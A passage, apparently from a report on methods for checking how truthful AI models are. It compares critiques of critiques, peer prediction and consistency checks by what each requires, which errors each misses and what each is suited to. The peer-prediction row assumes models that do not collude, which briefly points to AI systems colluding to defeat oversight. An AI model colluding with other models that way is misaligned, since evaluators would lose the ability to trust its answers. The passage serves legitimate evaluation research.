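| Critiques of critiques | Judge between competing critiques | Usually, errors on questions where all the original answers are wrong | Yes, to measure accuracy |
| Peer prediction | Assemble a large and diverse group of models that don't collude | Errors that the models share | Yes, to measure accuracy |

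The methods also suit different purposes. A company that wants to know which of two models is more truthful could use peer prediction, which only compares models with each other. To estimate how often a model is right, it would need exclusions from specialists. Criticism and consistency checks are more useful than either for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, because they can show that the answer is wrong or conflicts with another of the model's answers. If they find nothing, the company still has to judge how likely they were to find a mistake, and it can measure that only on questions with known answers.
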